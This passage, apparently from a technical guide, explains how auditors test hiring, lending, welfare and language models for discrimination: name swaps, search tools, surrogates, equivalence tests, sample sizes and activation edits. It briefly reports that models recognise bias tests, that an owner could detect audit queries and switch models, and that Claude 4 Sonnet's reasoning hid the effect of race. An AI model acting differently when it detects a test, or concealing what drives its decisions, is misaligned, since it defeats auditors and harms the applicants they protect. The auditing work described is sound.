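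Another problem with side-by-side comparisons is that models can recognise them as tests of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names from four racial groups, and the models ranked them equal every time. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties between racial groups don't show that the models are fair. Asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models described these comparisons as tests of bias 89% of the time. To get usable rankings, the researchers varied the quality of the applications and rotated the names, so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and each place in the list. The models then volunteered that it was a bias test only 2% of the time. In these disguised comparisons, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places. This was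 about twice the largest effect of race, though the two effects could be equal within the margin of error.

The audits disagree mainly because they tested different models on different tasks. None of them supports a general claim that "language models favour Black applicants" or "language models favour men". An employer that wants to know whether its own system is biased has to test that model with its own prompt and job descriptions, on the decision it uses the model to make.

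### What a changed name isolates

A paired test is a true experiment because everything except the name stays fixed, so any systematic change in the output comes from the name. The auditor has more trouble telling what about the name caused the change. Keita and colleagues note that names signal education, income and citizenship as well as race, and that even the number of fragments into which a model splits a name can affect results. An auditor can reduce the problem by using many names per group and by swapping names within a group. If changing one white-sounding name to another alters as many decisions as changing it to a Black-sounding name, the model is probably just unstable.

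A model may also fail to recognise the group that a résumé is meant to signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group in a sample of résumés that also mentioned affiliations and, for some groups, languages. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time. They recognised the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. An auditor learns very little from finding no gap for a group that the model does not recognise.

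Adding stronger signals can make it harder to isolate the effect of gender. The main résumés in this study also differed in wording, describing men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic", for instance. On 300 résumés with identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior recruiter. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the original gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

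The most serious limitation is that swapping names can miss bias that works through proxies. If the clue to group membership in the earlier surname example were a postcode, a model that copied the biased records would keep most of its penalty against group B, and swapping names would reveal none of it. Language models can use subtler clues. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research showing that models make racially biased decisions from dialect alone, and that nine models could infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés stripped of identifying details.

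If an auditor changes the postcode, school and hobbies along with the name, the two applications may no longer differ only in a signal of the protected attribute, because some of those details may be relevant to the job. A gap after swapping only the name is good evidence of disparate treatment. Finding no gap doesn't rule out disparate impact, which the auditor has to look for by comparing selection rates on realistic applications.

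### Searching for discriminatory pairs automatically

Auditors who write their own pairs will only test the cases they think of, but a program can generate pairs for them. AIwire's *Unlearning Racism and Sexism in Learning Machines* describes Themis, a tool that researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst presented in 2017. The auditor lists the model's input fields and their possible values. Themis then generates cases, changes only the protected attribute in each, and records how often the decision changes.

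In one test, the researchers applied Themis to a decision-tree program whose designers had tried to prevent gender discrimination. Changing gender alone altered the program's decision for more than 11% of individuals. In the same program, trained to be fair by gender, changing race altered the decision 38% of the time. A developer who had tested only for gender discrimination would have missed the larger effect of race.

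Random generation is inefficient when discrimination is rare. Aequitas, a tool from 2018, starts with a random search and then makes small changes to any discriminatory case it finds, because similar cases often get similar treatment. For example, a model might have three numerical fields with 100 possible values each, giving a million combinations, and treat men and women differently only inside a 10 × 10 × 10 block. A random search would need about 1,000 pairs on average to hit the block. From a typical point inside it, a one-step change to one field leaves the case inside the block 90% of the time, so Aequitas can quickly find many more examples.

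The example also shows why auditors should not use the proportion of hits to estimate the share of real applicants affected. Up to 90% of the pairs in the second phase would be discriminatory, compared with 0.1% of all combinations, but neither figure gives that share because real applicants are not spread evenly over the possible inputs. A generator may even produce an impossible applicant, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of work experience, so the auditor should check that a hit describes someone who could exist before relying on it. Finding no hits is weak evidence of fairness because there are so many possible cases.

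These tools also need a protected attribute that they can change. If the model has no field for sex, the search will report no discrimination by sex, even if the other fields reveal it perfectly. Language models take free text, so testers use substitution rules instead, such as replacing one name with another throughout a document. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends turning these rules into metamorphic tests, which specify how two answers should relate to each other without specifying the right answer to either. For a name swap, the two answers should be the same. These tests suit audits with biased labels because they need no labels, but they have the same weaknesses as name swaps done by hand. Some newer search tools use a network's internal gradients to find discriminatory cases sooner, but they require white-box access.

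### Fitting a simpler copy

The methods so far show what a model does in particular cases. An auditor who wants a general description can build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. The procedure resembles ordinary training, except that the black box's answers replace the recorded labels:

1. Choose a large set of inputs and record the model's answer to each.
2. Train a readable model on those answers, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of the features.
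3. Measure how often the copy agrees with the original on new queries, which is called its fidelity.
4. Read the copy to see which features drive its decisions.

A high-fidelity copy of a model can still miss the discrimination an auditor is looking for. Suppose a lender's model rejects every member of a group that makes up 2% of applicants, and approves everyone else above a certain income. A copy that uses income alone agrees with the original at least 98% of the time but omits the rule against the group. The limit derived earlier for validation scores also applies to copies. If a copy's scores differ from the original's by a mean squared error of 0.001, its average score for a 2% group can still be off by up to √(0.001/0.02), or about 0.22.

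Unlike a developer with fixed records, the auditor can remedy this by sending more queries about the small group. If that group makes up half of the queries, the same mean squared distance limits the error in its average score to 0.045. This works only if the auditor already suspects which group to oversample.

A copy that matches a model's predictions perfectly may still use different features. Black and colleagues' two credit-scoring models made the same predictions from different features, so a copy of one could use the other's features. When two features nearly always occur together in the queries, the copy can use whichever gives the simpler rule. An auditor can separate the two by querying unusual combinations, but the model may behave differently on those than on real applicants, and a dishonest firm could program it to recognise such queries.

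A copy is therefore more useful for identifying possible discrimination than for confirming it or ruling it out. If the copy deducts points for a postcode, the auditor can change a few hundred real applications to that postcode and see whether the original model's scores fall. The other tests are still needed even if the copy contains no suspicious rule.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Sometimes outsiders can obtain the model itself. From 2018, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score welfare recipients for fraud risk. An article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website reports that the model ranked roughly 30,000 people and officials considered the scores when deciding whom to investigate. The city paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors found that some of the data could lead to biased results and that people could not tell whether the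 algorithm had flagged them.

Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, spent two years trying to obtain the training data, code and model file for a system of this kind. It made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Working with WIRED, its reporters eventually got all three for Rotterdam's model. They rebuilt the system and ran it on invented profiles and, as van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe, on anonymized data about the city's residents.

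Running the Rotterdam model was more practical than reading it. According to *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, the model used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In such a model, the effect of one answer can depend on all the others. For example, being a woman might raise a single parent's score but lower someone else's, so a tester has to change the same characteristic in many different profiles before drawing a general conclusion.

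The reporters found that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender. It could discriminate by ethnicity without a field for it because it used people's language skills, which can be a proxy. The four-fifths rule, which compares groups' rates of favourable outcomes, might well have missed such a gap. Suppose a fraud model flags 10% of one group and 5% of another. The favourable outcome is not being flagged, so the rates are 90% and 95%. Their ratio is about 95%, well above the rule's 80% threshold.

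Experiments on the model could show which characteristics raised a person's score, but not whether people with those characteristics committed more fraud. Finding that out would require reliable outcome data on people the city had never investigated. The experiments also covered only the model's part in the decision, while officials chose whom to investigate, and their choices could have reduced or increased the disparity.

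The case supports Kleinberg and colleagues' argument, but it also shows how much that argument depends on the conditions they set. They call for rules that make organizations store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and open it to examination and experiment. An investigator could then trace a disparity to the outcome the designers chose to predict, the inputs they supplied, the way training combined those inputs, or disadvantages that arose outside the process. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

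Rotterdam had kept the components, but outsiders could not count on getting them. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, reports that city officials sent the journalists key information by accident. The city could have experimented on the model at any time, but it told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

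## How much testing would show that discrimination is absent?

Finding no significant gap in a small test doesn't show that a model is fair, because a small test can miss a sizable gap. Suppose an auditor checks 100 applicants from each of two groups, and the model selects exactly 50 from each. The measured gap is zero, but its 90% confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −11.6 to +11.6 percentage points. A model that selects one group 10 points less often could plausibly have produced the same result.

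Huang and Hooker (2026) point out in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that a non-significant result means only that the data contain too little evidence of a violation. With a large enough sample, even a trivial gap becomes significant, so a firm that has to pass a significance test has an incentive to collect as little data as it can.

### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the firm. The auditor first states a tolerance δ, the gap at which a disparity becomes unacceptable, and then presumes that the true gap is at least that large:

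presumption to reject: |gap| ≥ δ

The model passes only if the data reject this presumption. Donald Schuirmann introduced the method in 1987 for drug regulation, where a company may have to show that two versions of a drug behave alike. To run the test at the 5% level, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval and checks whether all of it lies between −δ and +δ. (The figure is 90% because the test allows a 5% error at each end.) Huang and Hooker add a third verdict for intervals that straddle the tolerance:

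| Selected from each group | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Tolerance of 3 points | Tolerance of 5 points | Tolerance of 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 and 50 of 100 | −11.6 to 11.6 | Insufficient information | Insufficient information | Insufficient information |
| 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,950 of 10,000 | −0.7 to 1.7 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,500 of 10,000 | 3.8 to 6.2 | Fail | Insufficient information | Pass |

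The last row is the large pool from the previous section, where chance could not explain the gap, but the model still passes with a tolerance of 7 points. Statistics cannot determine the right tolerance. Huang and Hooker require the auditor to set it, and make every other design choice, before looking at the data.

Some tolerance tests start from the opposite presumption, that the gap is acceptable until the data show otherwise. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) take this approach in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, as does *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026). It suits a regulator who wants to avoid false accusations, and Tang and colleagues also offer a more sensitive version for early warnings. But a model may pass such a test because the sample was small, so anyone who reads that a model "met the tolerance" needs to know which presumption the auditor used.

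Huang and Hooker tried their method on the prices that 34 car insurers in Illinois quoted to one standard customer, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with no accidents, in 923 zip codes. They allowed for a state measure of insurance risk and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. Every insurer failed the test, and quotes were between $34 and $158 a year higher in mostly non-white zip codes than in comparable white ones. The insurance industry disputes the risk measure, and Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration, not as a verdict on any insurer.

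They also found an error in how auditors usually calculate uncertainty. The standard formula assumes that prices vary randomly around the auditor's regression line, but an algorithm always quotes the same customer the same price. The gaps between the line and the actual prices come from the shape of the pricing rule. Correcting for this changed the margins of error by a factor of up to 2.6, in either direction. In a separate test for rating factors that act as proxies for race, the corrected formula flagged 16 of the 34 insurers, while the usual one flagged none.

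### How many people an audit needs

An auditor can work out the necessary sample before starting. To detect a gap d between two groups with selection rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here z₁ depends on the significance level and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%. z₂ depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real gap, and is 0.84 for 80% power. The square of their sum is 7.84. When both selection rates are near 50%, the term in square brackets is about 0.5, so n is about 3.92/d². Detecting a 5-point gap requires 3.92/0.05², or about 1,570 people per group. Detecting a 1-point gap requires 25 times as many, about 39,200 per group, because n is proportional to 1/d².

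The sample for an equivalence test depends on how far inside the tolerance the model really is. With a tolerance of 5 points and selection rates near 50%, a model needs these numbers for an 80% chance of passing:

| True gap | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 1,710 |
| 2 points | 3,430 |
| 4 points | 30,900 |

All three models meet the standard, but proving it for the last one takes 18 times as much data as for the first. A developer who aims well below the tolerance will need much less data for the audit.

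These figures assume groups of equal size. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, note that guidance has tended to ignore unequal groups. If one group makes up 10% of the sample, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 870 of its members and 7,850 other people, or 8,720 in total instead of 3,140. Adding more people from the majority barely reduces the number needed from the smaller group, which cannot fall below 785.

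Audits that compare error rates need even more people. True-positive rates, for instance, are calculated only from qualified applicants, so if one applicant in five is qualified, the auditor has to sample five times as many applicants as the formula gives.

Many published tests fall short of these numbers. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) reports that held-out sets in studies of higher education rarely exceed 2,000 students. If 10% of 2,000 students belong to a minority and selection rates are near 50%, a gap in those rates must be at least 10 percentage points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The paper suggests that low power may explain why some studies find bias and others don't in seemingly similar conditions, and it recommends pooling data from several institutions.

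### When a test finds no failures at all

Suppose an auditor runs a paired test on n random pairs and sees no decision change. If the model treats a share r of all pairs differently, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives r ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no changed decisions in 3,000 pairs, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%. Among a million applicants, that could still mean up to about 1,000 people whose decision depends on their race or sex.

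The hypothetical model in the previous section discriminated in 1,000 of its million input combinations, a rate of one in 1,000, which is exactly this limit. An auditor who tried 3,000 random combinations would have about a 5% chance of missing the discrimination entirely. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would require 300,000 pairs without a failure.

The rule holds only for pairs drawn at random from the population of interest, so it gives no limit for 3,000 pairs that an auditor wrote by hand. It also applies separately to each group. If only 30 of the 3,000 pairs describe disabled applicants, the failure rate for that group could be nearly 10%.

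### Combinations of attributes

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the extreme example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the classifier would pass separate tests for race and sex, because it accepts half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all white people. Yet it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

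Checking combinations multiplies the groups and shrinks each one. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2ᵈ combinations. In a sample of 100,000 people spread evenly over them, the smallest gap between two combinations that a test has an 80% chance of detecting grows quickly:

| Attributes | Combinations | People in each | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50,000 | 0.9 points |
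| 3 | 8 | 12,500 | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 32 | 3,125 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1,024 | 98 | 20 points |

Real populations are uneven, so the rarest combinations of traits are much harder to test. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) charts how many rejections a group of each size needs for a statistically significant result. If a model rejects 40% of people overall, a group of 10 needs at least 8 rejections. Groups below a certain size fall into what the paper calls a "no-power" zone, where the result would not be significant even if the model rejected every member. The zone widens as rejection becomes more common. By a simple binomial calculation, it covers groups of up to three people when the model rejects 40% overall, and up to 28 when it rejects 90%.

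Testing many groups also produces false alarms. A perfectly fair model tested on 1,024 combinations at the 5% level would fail about 51 of the tests by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the sample needed to detect a 5-point gap from 1,570 people per group to about 4,800. Tang and colleagues use a less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. They prove that it works for large samples when the groups don't overlap.

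Kearns and colleagues are more optimistic about data, noting that the sample needed to check all 2ᵈ combinations grows only in proportion to d. But they measure unfairness as a group's gap multiplied by its share of the population, so a 50-point gap against 1% of people counts the same as a 1-point gap against half of them. The sample stays manageable because even large gaps against small groups count for little under this definition.

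### Why searching for the worst-treated group is hard

Even with unlimited data, an auditor has to find the group that a model treats worst. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is as hard as a well-known problem in learning theory. The two problems are related because knowing who belongs to a group that a model treats unusually helps to predict the model's decisions.

Suppose a classifier accepts half of all people and favours a group that makes up a share α of the population, with an acceptance rate β above average. An observer who knows only who belongs to the group could guess that the classifier accepts its members and rejects everyone else. The accepted members of the group make up α(1/2 + β) of the population. The rejected people outside it make up 1/2 − α + α(1/2 + β). The observer is right about both, so:

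accuracy of the guess = 1/2 + 2αβ

In the example above, Black men have α = 1/4 and β = 1/2, so an observer who guesses that the classifier accepts only Black men is right 75% of the time. If the classifier disfavours a group, the observer instead guesses that it rejects only that group. The larger the weighted gap αβ, the more accurate the guesses, so finding the group with the largest weighted gap is the same task as finding the best simple predictor of the classifier's decisions.

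Learning theorists call a version of that task weak agnostic learning. It is "agnostic" because no rule has to fit the data perfectly, and "weak" because the learner only has to do somewhat better than tossing a coin. Formally, a class of rules G is (a, b)-weakly agnostically learnable if an efficient algorithm exists that, whenever some rule in G has an error of at most 1/2 − a, will very probably find one with an error of at most 1/2 − b. For classifiers that accept half of all people, and any small ε, the theorem has two directions:

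- If an efficient auditor can find a group in G with a weighted gap of γ/2 − ε whenever one with a gap of γ/2 exists, then G is (γ, γ/2 − ε)-weakly agnostically learnable.
- If G is (γ, γ − ε)-weakly agnostically learnable, then an efficient auditor can find a group with a weighted gap of (γ − ε)/2 whenever one with a gap of γ exists.

Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm always succeeds at weak agnostic learning, even for simple rules such as combinations of attributes ("female, over 50 and disabled") or weighted sums of attributes with a cut-off. So no efficient audit can always find the discrimination either.

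A computer can easily check every combination of the handful of attributes that most laws protect. It can check 1,024 combinations almost instantly, and the auditor will have too few people in some groups before computing time becomes a limit. Computation becomes difficult when groups depend on dozens of attributes, or on continuous ones such as age and income.

The theorem is also useful in practice, because any learning method that works on a dataset will work as an auditor there too. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) used ordinary linear regression to search for badly treated groups in four datasets of between 396 and 2,053 records. In all but the law-student dataset, models trained to equalize false-positive rates on each attribute separately still treated some groups defined by combinations of attributes much worse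 than others.

A search of this kind can prove that a disparity exists but cannot rule out a larger one. To see whether regression was missing disparities, the researchers checked 400 groups one by one in the data on crime in US communities, each defined by a weighted sum of a community's white and Black population shares. At first, 61% of the groups had a weighted gap above 0.02, equivalent to a gap of 20 percentage points for a group that makes up a tenth of the population. After 1,301 rounds of retraining against the groups that regression found, none of the 400 had a weighted gap above 0.0028. This is reassuring, but the check covered only two attributes and used the training records.

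The choice of test also affects such searches. *FairTree* (2026) reports simulations with 500 people in which one version of its search usually found a disparity against a minority of 20%, while another rarely did at any minority size.

### Choosing the most informative queries

The sample sizes so far assume that the auditor picks cases at random. Active auditing uses the answers already received to decide what to ask next, which can save a lot of queries when a company limits or charges for access. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed a method called BAFA for language models that score text. It estimates how much better a model ranks cases from one group than from another. Ranking quality here is AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The method works as follows:

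1. Query the model on a small starting set drawn from both groups.
2. Train two small stand-in models that both reproduce the answers so far to within a set margin. Push one towards the largest possible gap between the groups, and the other towards the smallest.
3. Treat the two gaps as the upper and lower limits on the true one. If they are close enough, stop and report the midpoint.
4. Otherwise, query the cases on which the stand-ins disagree most, and return to step 2.

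Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased, and on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, which they asked to infer people's occupations from short biographies. They counted the queries needed to bring the average error of the estimate below a threshold, and compared BAFA with random sampling in fixed proportions from each group:

| Audited model | Error threshold | Random sampling | BAFA |
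|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 5,956 | 144 |
| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 452 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 1,748 | 340 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 212 | 148 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row was measured on a severe, artificial bias, with an AUC gap of about 0.14. The fivefold saving on GPT-4.1-mini at the same threshold is probably a better guide to real audits. The last row means little because the true gaps there were between 0.02 and 0.045, so an auditor who estimated a gap of zero without sending any queries would have been within 0.05.

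BAFA reduces the number of queries, but the auditor still needs the right answer for every case in the pool, and any bias in those labels carries over into the result. Repeatedly training the stand-ins also takes considerable computing power, which Hartmann and colleagues concede is awkward for a method meant to help auditors with few resources. More importantly, the limits in step 3 are reliable only if the stand-ins can imitate the audited model. The true gap fell between the limits more than 95% of the time for the hate-speech detector, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the limits in such cases as "an operational proxy rather than a coverage guarantee". BAFA can therefore estimate a gap with few queries, but an auditor who has to certify that the gap is within a tolerance should still confirm it on a random sample.

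Even with random samples, an auditor who recalculates an ordinary test after every query and stops at the first pass will approve bad models more than 5% of the time. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops tolerance tests for data that arrive one query at a time.

### Theoretical limits on active auditing

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) works out how many queries an active audit needs in principle. Each query contains one person from every group, and the model's owner reveals only how the decisions differ. With two groups, the answer is +1 if the model accepts only the first person, −1 if it accepts only the second, and 0 if it treats them alike. The average answer over random queries equals the gap in selection rates, however the auditor pairs people. The owner never has to disclose an individual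 decision, which makes it harder for an auditor to copy the model.

The auditor starts with a class of candidate "bias probes", rules that predict the answer to any such query. After each answer, the auditor discards the probes that predicted it wrongly, and queries only cases on which the remaining ones disagree. To find a probe that is wrong on at most a share ε of queries, the auditor needs, ignoring constants and logarithms:

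- at least max{D, min(s, 1/ε)} queries
- at most min{s, D/ε} queries

The star number s describes the auditor's worst case. It is the largest possible number of alternatives to a baseline probe that each differ from the baseline on just one query, with a different query for each alternative. The auditor has to check every one of these queries, because each is the only one that can tell its alternative apart from the baseline. The 1/ε appears because the auditor can ignore differences that affect less than a share ε of cases. The Daniely–Shwartz dimension D measures how freely the candidates' answers can vary from query to query.

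By comparison, estimating the selection rates of k groups directly takes around k/ε² queries, or 20,000 for two groups and an accuracy of 0.01. A probe that is wrong on 0.5% of queries also gives the gap between the two rates to within 0.01. If D were 10, an active auditor would therefore need at most about 10/0.005, or 2,000, queries.

These savings depend on one of the candidate probes matching the audited model. This assumption is plausible for a simple credit-scoring formula but hard to justify for a large language model. In experiments on three small datasets, the method's errors after 1,000 queries were generally much smaller than those of direct estimation or model reconstruction, although reconstruction was almost perfect when it identified the right model.

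Ajarra and Basu also consider an owner who falsifies some answers to hide a disparity. For each query, the auditor can ask about many similar cases and take the most common answer. If each answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, their formula requires about 530 similar cases per query in an audit of 1,000 queries. This method fails if the owner can falsify most of the answers, for instance by recognising the auditor and switching to a fairer model.

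### How long an audit result stays valid

An audit describes one version of a model, and companies often change their models. Huang and Hooker advise auditors to send all their queries within a short period and record the model version with each answer. A full audit can take months, so the model may change before the auditor reports.

Yan and Zhang had earlier treated an update as safe only if the new model gave the same answers as the old one on a chosen set of test cases. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that this set is large enough to determine the whole model, so the rule effectively forbids updates. They ask instead which updates would leave the audited quantity unchanged. The owner declares the class of models it might switch to, and the auditor looks for those whose gap in selection rates is within ε of the current model's. Ajarra and Basu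 call these models the prospect class.

On this view, an audit result stays valid through any number of updates within the prospect class and lapses at the first update outside it. The more freedom the owner wants to change the model, the larger the sample needed. For a declared list of N models, finding one that preserves the gap takes a sample of order (18/ε²) × ln(8N/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. Taking the constants at face value, with ε and δ both at 0.05, that is about 86,000 cases for a thousand models and 136,000 for a million. If the declared class is flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions on any number of cases, no sample is large enough.

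In their experiments, Ajarra and Basu replaced a simple model with neural networks or random forests. With 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on criminal-justice data and 0.8 points on student data. An auditor whose estimate was off by 2.3 points could not tell whether an update had widened the gap by one point.

Keeping the same gap is also a weak condition. A company could replace a model that accepts half of every group with the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. The gaps by race and by sex would both stay at zero, so an auditor who tested each attribute separately would count the update as harmless. The result also doesn't carry over to a different population. If a lender starts to advertise in new areas, its selection rates can shift even if the model stays the same.

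An auditor who has kept the test cases can check an update with less effort by running the old and new versions of the classifier on them. A group's selection rate cannot move by more than the share of its members whose decision changed. If the update changes 0.5% of decisions in each of two groups, the gap between their selection rates moves by at most one percentage point. If no decision changes among 3,000 random members of each group, the auditor can use the rule of three to be about 90% confident that the gap has moved by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

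## What does access to the model's internals add?

All the tests so far compare a model's outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can also examine the numbers the model computes as it turns an application into a decision. The auditor can then ask whether the model represents an applicant's race or sex, and whether that information changes its decisions. These are separate questions, because a model can represent something without using it.

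### Dividing a score among the features

Feature attribution divides a model's score for one case among that case's features. The best-known method uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. An auditor can calculate it from queries alone, but access to the weights makes the calculation much faster for some kinds of model.

Suppose a school's model gives a typical applicant 50 points. A strong exam result adds 20. A postcode in a certain district subtracts 12 points if the applicant's results are ordinary and 18 if they are strong. The model also receives the applicant's race, but race does not affect the score. An applicant from group B who has strong results and lives in the district scores 52.

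To explain the 2-point difference from the typical applicant, who belongs to group A and lives elsewhere, the auditor switches the three features to this applicant's values one at a time and records each change in the score. The changes depend on the order of the switches, so the Shapley value averages them over all six orders:

| Order of switches | Exam | Postcode | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, postcode, race | +20 | −18 | 0 |
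| Exam, race, postcode | +20 | −18 | 0 |
| Race, exam, postcode | +20 | −18 | 0 |
| Postcode, exam, race | +14 | −12 | 0 |
| Postcode, race, exam | +14 | −12 | 0 |
| Race, postcode, exam | +14 | −12 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +17 | −15 | 0 |

The averages always add up to the total difference, here 17 − 15 + 0 = 2. For n features, the value for feature i is:

sum over all sets S that exclude i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

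Here v(S) is the score after the auditor switches the features in S, |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i.

The attribution for race is zero for every applicant, but this does not show that the model is free of discrimination. If 95% of group B and 5% of group A live in the district, the postcode rule lowers the scores of applicants with strong results by an average of 17.1 points in group B and 0.9 in group A. The two groups end up about 16 points apart even though their results are equally strong.

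Another common version of the method gives a different answer. It starts from the average score of all applicants and measures how the expected score changes as the auditor learns each feature. If the groups are equally large and everyone has strong results, the average is 61. Learning that an applicant belongs to group B lowers the expected score to 52.9, because it makes the postcode penalty more likely. Learning the postcode lowers it to 52, whether or not the auditor knows the race. Averaged over the two orders in which the auditor can learn the features, the change is −4.05 for race and −4.95 for postcode, even though the model still ignores race. A reader therefore needs to know which version the auditor used to interpret an attribution for race.

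*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that explanations based only on queries often misidentify the causes of a model's decisions, and that a dishonest firm can manipulate such explanations to make harmful decisions look innocent.

### Reading a characteristic from the activations

A language model that reads a résumé has no separate input for race or sex. It turns the text into long lists of numbers, known as activations, and computes new ones at each of its layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a characteristic from the activations at one layer:

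probability that the applicant is a woman = σ(w · h + c)

Here h is the list of activations, w and c are numbers the auditor fits on labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe is accurate on résumés the auditor did not use to fit it, the model represents sex at that layer.

Such findings are common. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2019 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found that representations of professional biographies encode the person's gender. This is unsurprising in a language model, which needs information about gender to predict the right pronoun.

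An accurate probe does not show that the model uses the detected information in a decision. For example, a layer might have two activations, one for qualifications and one for sex, and the final score might equal 1 × the first + 0 × the second. A probe could read the applicant's sex perfectly from this layer, but changing the second activation would leave every score the same.

A failed probe can be more informative. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor testing whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than a set of harmless answers. But the failure of one linear probe is weaker evidence, because the model may store the information in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

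Probes can also mislead an auditor about whether a repair has worked. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), researchers edited the activations of Meta's Llama-2-7B so that it would favour words of the opposite gender. Three standard methods succeeded in 81% to 93% of cases. Yet new probes recovered the original gender with 89% to 99% accuracy, compared with 78% before any edit, perhaps because the edits left a trace. The paper's own method succeeded in 99% of cases and reduced the probes' accuracy to 63%, but it also damaged other information, lowering the accuracy of probes for profession from 56.2% to 49.5%.

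### Karvonen and Marks on hiring

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, an auditor has to change that information and see whether the output changes. Karvonen and Marks did this for hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models 111 real résumés from information technology, varied the names to signal race and sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions to avoid bias.

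These instructions worked in a bare prompt but failed once the researchers added details of a real company. With text from Meta's careers page, the racial gap in interview rates rose from 2% to 11% in Mistral Small 24B, in favour of Black candidates, the largest rise among the four open models. The same details produced gaps of 6% to 9% in three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are averages over the four instructions, so they are smaller than the 15% maximum mentioned earlier. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

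When the researchers asked the commercial models to reason before answering, the gap disappeared, but it returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, changing the name reversed the decision on 63 résumés, but the model's reasoning never mentioned race or sex as a factor, so reading it would not have exposed the bias. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that instructions to ignore race and gender are unreliable. They reduced the bias only partly, and they moved the models' answers further from the ones the models gave when the prompt omitted that information.

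Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the activations directly:

1. Run the model on invented decision scenarios about people from two groups, such as Black and white people, and average each group's activations at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjust for how much each activation normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u that separates the groups.
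3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. While the model reads a real résumé, move each list of activations v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Because u has length 1, v′ · u always equals b. If white candidates averaged 3 along this direction and Black candidates averaged 1, every candidate would end up at 2. The edit doesn't change the part of v at right angles to u. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit at every layer and every word, for race and sex together.

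The edit reduced the gaps in the open models to less than 1% in most tests and less than 2.5% in all of them. The researchers derived the directions from invented scenarios and tested the edit on real résumés, so the inputs were new. The edit also worked when they replaced Meta with General Motors and asked for only the top 10% of candidates. However, Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier study by Nguyen and Tan in which a similar edit roughly halved racial bias but worked poorly on prompts with a different format.

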